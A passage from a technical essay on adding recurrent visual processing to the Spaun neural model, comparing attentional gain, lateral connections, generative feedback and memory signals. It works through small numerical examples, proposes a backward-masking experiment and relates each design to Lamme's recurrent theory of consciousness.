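| Attentional gain | A downward signal that weakens everything outside the attended part of the image | A spiking model of two visual areas, separate from Spaun |
| Lateral connections | Links between units in the same layer | Other networks, both spiking and non-spiking; hypothetical for Spaun |
| Generative feedback | Signals from each layer about what the layer below should contain | Deep Boltzmann machines; hypothetical for Spaun |
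| Signals from working memory | A route from remembered digits back to IT | Hypothetical |

### Attentional gain

In Spaun's supplement, Eliasmith and colleagues write that they have an attention model they could integrate directly. Bobier developed this model in *The Attentional Routing Circuit* (2011), a doctoral thesis from Eliasmith's laboratory. Bobier, Stewart and Eliasmith published a shorter account in *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* (2014).

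The circuit does not choose what to attend to. Once some other process has chosen a target, the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, sends the target's size and position to the top of the visual hierarchy. Control neurons there pass the information down to V4, and from V4 it goes to V2 and V1. Each level consists of columns, small groups of neurons that receive input from one region of the level below. A column's control neurons work out where in that region the target lies, and the column then reduces the signals from everywhere else. The gain on a signal from position $x$ follows a bell-shaped curve:

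$g(x) = e^{-(x-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$

where $\mu$ is the position the column should favour and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. Suppose that two patterns lie at −0.75 and 0.75 and the circuit attends to the one on the left, with a width of 0.75. The gain is 1 for the left pattern and $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, for the right one.

The gain multiplies a signal, so it cannot create one. If something covers a stroke of a digit, the stroke sends no signal for attention to multiply.

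Bobier and colleagues tested the circuit against three studies of monkeys, using the same settings each time. For the first study, they simulated 100 versions of the model with randomly varied neurons, each representing one monkey. When attention moved to a pattern inside a neuron's receptive field (the part of the image it responds to), the receptive field moved about a third of the way towards the pattern and shrank by 14%. Its peak response did not change significantly. All three results were statistically indistinguishable from the recordings in monkeys. In the second simulation, attending to a moving pattern made neurons respond about 37% more strongly than attending to a competing one, without changing which directions of motion they preferred. In the third, attention scaled up the responses of 199 of 200 model neurons at all levels of contrast. This kind of scaling was also the best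 description of 45 of the 56 neurons in the monkeys.

This is good evidence that one simple mechanism could produce several effects of attention. But the simulations covered only nine columns in V1 and one in MT (another name for V5), arranged in a single line. Bobier explains that computing power limited the spiking version to two areas, and proposes joining the circuit to Tang and Eliasmith's digit network as future work. *Leveraging Spiking Deep Neural Networks to Understand the Neural Mechanisms* (2022) studies attention in larger spiking networks that search real-world images, comparing two kinds of gain along with the suppression of internal noise.

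Connecting the circuit to Spaun could be difficult because the circuit depends on which part of the image each unit represents. In Tang's version of the digit network, each first-layer unit receives input from a randomly placed patch of the image, and the layers above have no map of the image. If Spaun's layers have the same wiring, attention could act on the connections from the pixels to V1 but would have no positions to select at V2 or V4. Eliasmith and colleagues caution that such extensions would not necessarily be simple.

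The circuit also lacks a closed loop, which matters more for Lamme's theory. Its control signals travel down and its visual signals travel up, but the visual neurons do not influence the control neurons, so a change in V1 cannot affect V1 again through the circuit. To close the loop, Spaun would have to select its target using the output of its own visual layers, for instance by finding a possible digit in IT and then attending to its position.

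Even the downward route is uncertain. Bobier considers two alternatives to it. The control signals could reach every visual area at once, or they could pass through the thalamus between levels. The columns could calculate the same gains in all three versions, but for Lamme it matters whether a signal to V1 comes from a higher visual area or from outside the visual cortex.

### Lateral connections within a layer

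A simpler change would be to connect V1 units that detect neighbouring pieces of a stroke so that they excite each other. If a smudge hid a small part of the stroke, the units on either side would partly activate the unit for the hidden part. Other connections could be inhibitory, so that a unit for a vertical edge suppressed one for a horizontal edge in the same place.

The restricted Boltzmann machines in Spaun's visual hierarchy do not allow lateral connections, so the modeller would need a different training method. Tang's denoising procedure is a partial precedent, because its extra layer predicts each first-layer unit from the other units in the same layer. Lateral connections also helped Spoerer and colleagues' networks recognise partly hidden digits. Neither example uses spiking neurons, although other researchers have built spiking networks with lateral connections.

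These connections would have little effect on how a well-trained network recognizes clean digits, because the image already activates every unit along the stroke.

### Generative feedback between layers

The most direct way to give Spaun the kind of recurrence that Lamme describes would be to run the downward visual weights while it looks at an image. A unit $j$ in V2, for example, would receive input from V1 below and V4 above:

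$h_j \leftarrow \sigma\left(\sum_i w_{ij} x_i + \beta \sum_k u_{jk} y_k + c_j\right)$

Here $x_i$ are the values in the layer below and $y_k$ are those in the layer above. The upward weights are $w_{ij}$, the downward weights are $u_{jk}$, and $c_j$ is the unit's constant. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the feedback. If $\beta$ is 0, the rule is the one-way rule for Spaun's existing layers. If $\beta$ is 1 and each connection has the same weight in both directions, it is the rule Tang gives for a deep Boltzmann machine.

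Two units are enough to show what the feedback does. The lower unit, F, detects the crossbar of a 4. The higher unit, D, responds to the whole digit and gets half its input from F and half from the other strokes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit limits its total to between 0 and 1 instead of using the squashing function $\sigma$:

$F_t = \text{limit}(a + \beta D_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = \text{limit}(0.5\,r + 0.5\,F_t)$

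The input $a$ is 1 if the crossbar is visible, $r$ is 1 if the other strokes are visible, and $D_0$ is 0.

For a clean 4, both units reach 1 on the first pass and the feedback changes nothing. If something covers the crossbar, $a$ is 0 and F is silent at first. The first two columns of results show what happens next when $\beta$ is 0.8. The last two show F's activity when the screen is blank but noise has given F a starting value of 0.1.

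| Pass | F, crossbar covered, β = 0.8 | D, crossbar covered, β = 0.8 | F, blank screen, β = 0.8 | F, blank screen, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.016 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

The visible strokes activate D, D activates F, and F then gives D more support. F ends up at two-thirds of its normal strength, although the crossbar sends no signal.

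On a blank screen, each pass around the loop multiplies the activity by half of $\beta$, so noise dies away if $\beta$ is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. With $\beta$ at 4, F is soon fully active and the network represents a crossbar when there is no image. Strong feedback would restore a covered crossbar faster, bringing it to full strength on the second pass, but the visual loop would then act as a memory and keep representing the crossbar after the digit had gone.

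Even the weaker feedback can be misleading, because F rises to 0.65 whenever the other strokes are visible, whether something is covering the crossbar or the writer never drew one. To tell these cases apart, the network would also need to represent the object covering the crossbar.

### Signals from working memory to vision

Spaun's memory could also influence its visual processing. Suppose Spaun has a 4 in memory and predicts another. It would have to recover FOUR from the stored list, convert the concept into a visual pointer of fifty numbers, and send this to IT. Spaun's builders describe a conversion from visual pointers to concepts but not the reverse. Because FOUR does not preserve the handwriting, the signal would describe some standard 4. The action-selection loop could control when it is sent.

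If the next character were halfway between a 4 and a 9, this signal could make Spaun read it as a 4. That would be a disadvantage in the serial memory task, where one digit doesn't help predict the next. If the screen were blank, the signal would still produce the pattern for a 4 in IT, which seems more like imagining a digit than seeing one.

IT's response to clean digits would be the same as before if the route stayed closed. Even with the route open, V1, V2 and V4 would respond as before unless IT had its own connections down to them.

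### What the modeller would have to build

A modeller could add downward weights to Spaun's three lower layers without making them spike, but most of the loop would then consist of lists of numbers. Running the loop through simulated neurons would require the spiking layers that Eliasmith and colleagues left out to save computing power. Attention would also need control neurons. Bobier and colleagues use 1400 neurons per column. If that number also worked for a two-dimensional image, dividing the 28-by-28 grid into 49 squares of 4 by 4 pixels, with one column per square, would take about 69,000 neurons for a single level.

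The loops also need time to settle. In the example, F comes within 3% of its final value after four trips around the loop. With Spaun's fast 10-millisecond connections in both directions, this would take roughly 80 milliseconds. If the downward step were as slow as Spaun's existing recurrent connections, at 50 milliseconds, it would take about 240 milliseconds, which is longer than each character is shown. A full network might be slower still, since Tang reports that a deep Boltzmann machine needs about 25 rounds of updates to ensure that it settles. Changing the values more gradually can help the network settle, but it still has to repeat the calculation.

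Stability is harder to guarantee in a whole layer than in two units. Feedback that is stable for most patterns of activity may still amplify one combination of features, which the noise of spiking neurons will eventually produce. The modeller would therefore have to check the pattern that the loop amplifies most.

Finally, the network would need retraining with the feedback running. Spaun's layers learned weights that work when each receives input only from below, so input from above would change the fifty numbers at IT. The connections that turn those numbers into concepts and drawing movements would need adjusting too. Hunsberger's method of adding noise during training would be especially useful, because in a loop the noise from one pass affects the next.

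### How the theory would classify each design

In the table, "candidate" means that Spaun's vision would have the recurrence the theory requires. Whether it would then be conscious depends on whether Lamme's more disputed claim, that local recurrence is enough, is true.

| Change | If higher and lower visual areas must exchange signals | If horizontal connections count too | If the loop must organise the scene | Spaun's answers on clean digits |
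|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional gain | Unconscious, unless the visual layers help choose the target | The same | Probably unconscious, because selecting a region does not group its features | Unchanged if the attended area covers the digit |
| Lateral connections | Unconscious | Candidate | Candidate if they group strokes | Almost unchanged after retraining |
| Generative feedback | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate if it groups or completes features | Almost unchanged after retraining |
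| Memory signals to IT only | Unconscious | Unconscious | Probably unconscious | Unchanged while the route is closed |

The choice between these designs does not matter under two other readings of the theory. If consciousness requires living tissue, none of the designs is enough. If any loop that carries visual content is sufficient, Spaun may not need any of them.

The prediction for clean digits assumes successful retraining. Tang's experiments give it some support, since denoising hardly changed the error rate on clean digits. Spaun would also count, recall lists and answer questions as before, because these tasks depend on the concepts it gets from vision. Generative feedback could therefore change what the theory implies about Spaun without changing what the model writes.

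### A masking test

Backward masking would be a good way to find out what the feedback contributes. The test would compare three networks:

- the intact model with generative feedback
- the same model with $\beta$ set to 0
- a feedforward network, trained separately, that identifies unmasked digits as accurately as the intact model

The researcher shows a handwritten digit, clean or half covered, and after 20, 40, 80, 120 or 200 milliseconds replaces it with a mask made of scrambled pieces of other digits. On comparison trials, a blank screen replaces the digit instead, which separates the effect of the mask from that of a short exposure.

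Spaun's written answers would not be a fair measure, because an image must last at least 150 milliseconds to enter working memory. A classifier should instead read the digit directly from the activity in IT. The researcher should also record the V1 units that normally respond to the covered strokes.

Spaun's standard tasks do not provide this test, because each 150-millisecond image is followed by a blank long enough for IT's response to fade. Eliasmith and colleagues explain that the blanks also let the model detect when the same digit appears twice in a row. The researcher would need a mask that Spaun does not treat as the next character.

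Very early masks would affect all three networks. If the visual hierarchy again consists of four linear stages with time constants of 10 milliseconds, one can calculate how strong the digit's contribution to IT becomes before the mask replaces it:

| Delay before the mask | Peak contribution of the digit to IT, without feedback |
|---|---|
| 20 ms | 42% of its full strength |
| 40 ms | 73% |
| 80 ms | 97% |

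A mask that appears after 20 milliseconds interferes with the digit even in a one-way chain of visual areas. After 80 milliseconds the upward response is almost complete, but slow feedback has barely begun to restore covered strokes. The most informative trials would therefore use half-covered digits and mask delays of 80 milliseconds or more.

The feedforward network has to match the intact model in speed as well as accuracy. A deeper network might identify covered digits as accurately, but each extra layer would slow its response and give a late mask more time to interfere. The researcher could compensate by shortening the network's time constants.

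| Result with half-covered digits and late masks | What it would suggest about the mechanism |
|---|---|
| The mask lowers accuracy only in the intact model | The mask interrupts feedback that was restoring the digit |
| The mask affects the intact model and the matched feedforward network equally | Difficult images take longer to process, with or without feedback |
| The mask affects all three networks | The mask disturbs the upward signals, even at these delays |
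| The mask affects none of them | The feedback finishes early or contributes little |

Accuracy without a mask would help to explain the last result. If the intact model is much more accurate without a mask than the version with $\beta$ set to 0, its feedback is useful and must have finished before the mask arrived. The V1 recordings can also test this, because activity for the covered strokes should appear late in the intact model and disappear when the mask interrupts the feedback.

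None of these results would settle whether the intact model experiences the digit. If Lamme's theory requires an exchange between higher and lower areas, the wiring alone makes the intact model a candidate for experience and rules out the other two networks, even if a mask affects all three in the same way. A global workspace theorist could accept the same measurements and still deny that any of the networks consciously sees the digit, because the test does not show whether the information in IT becomes available across the whole model.
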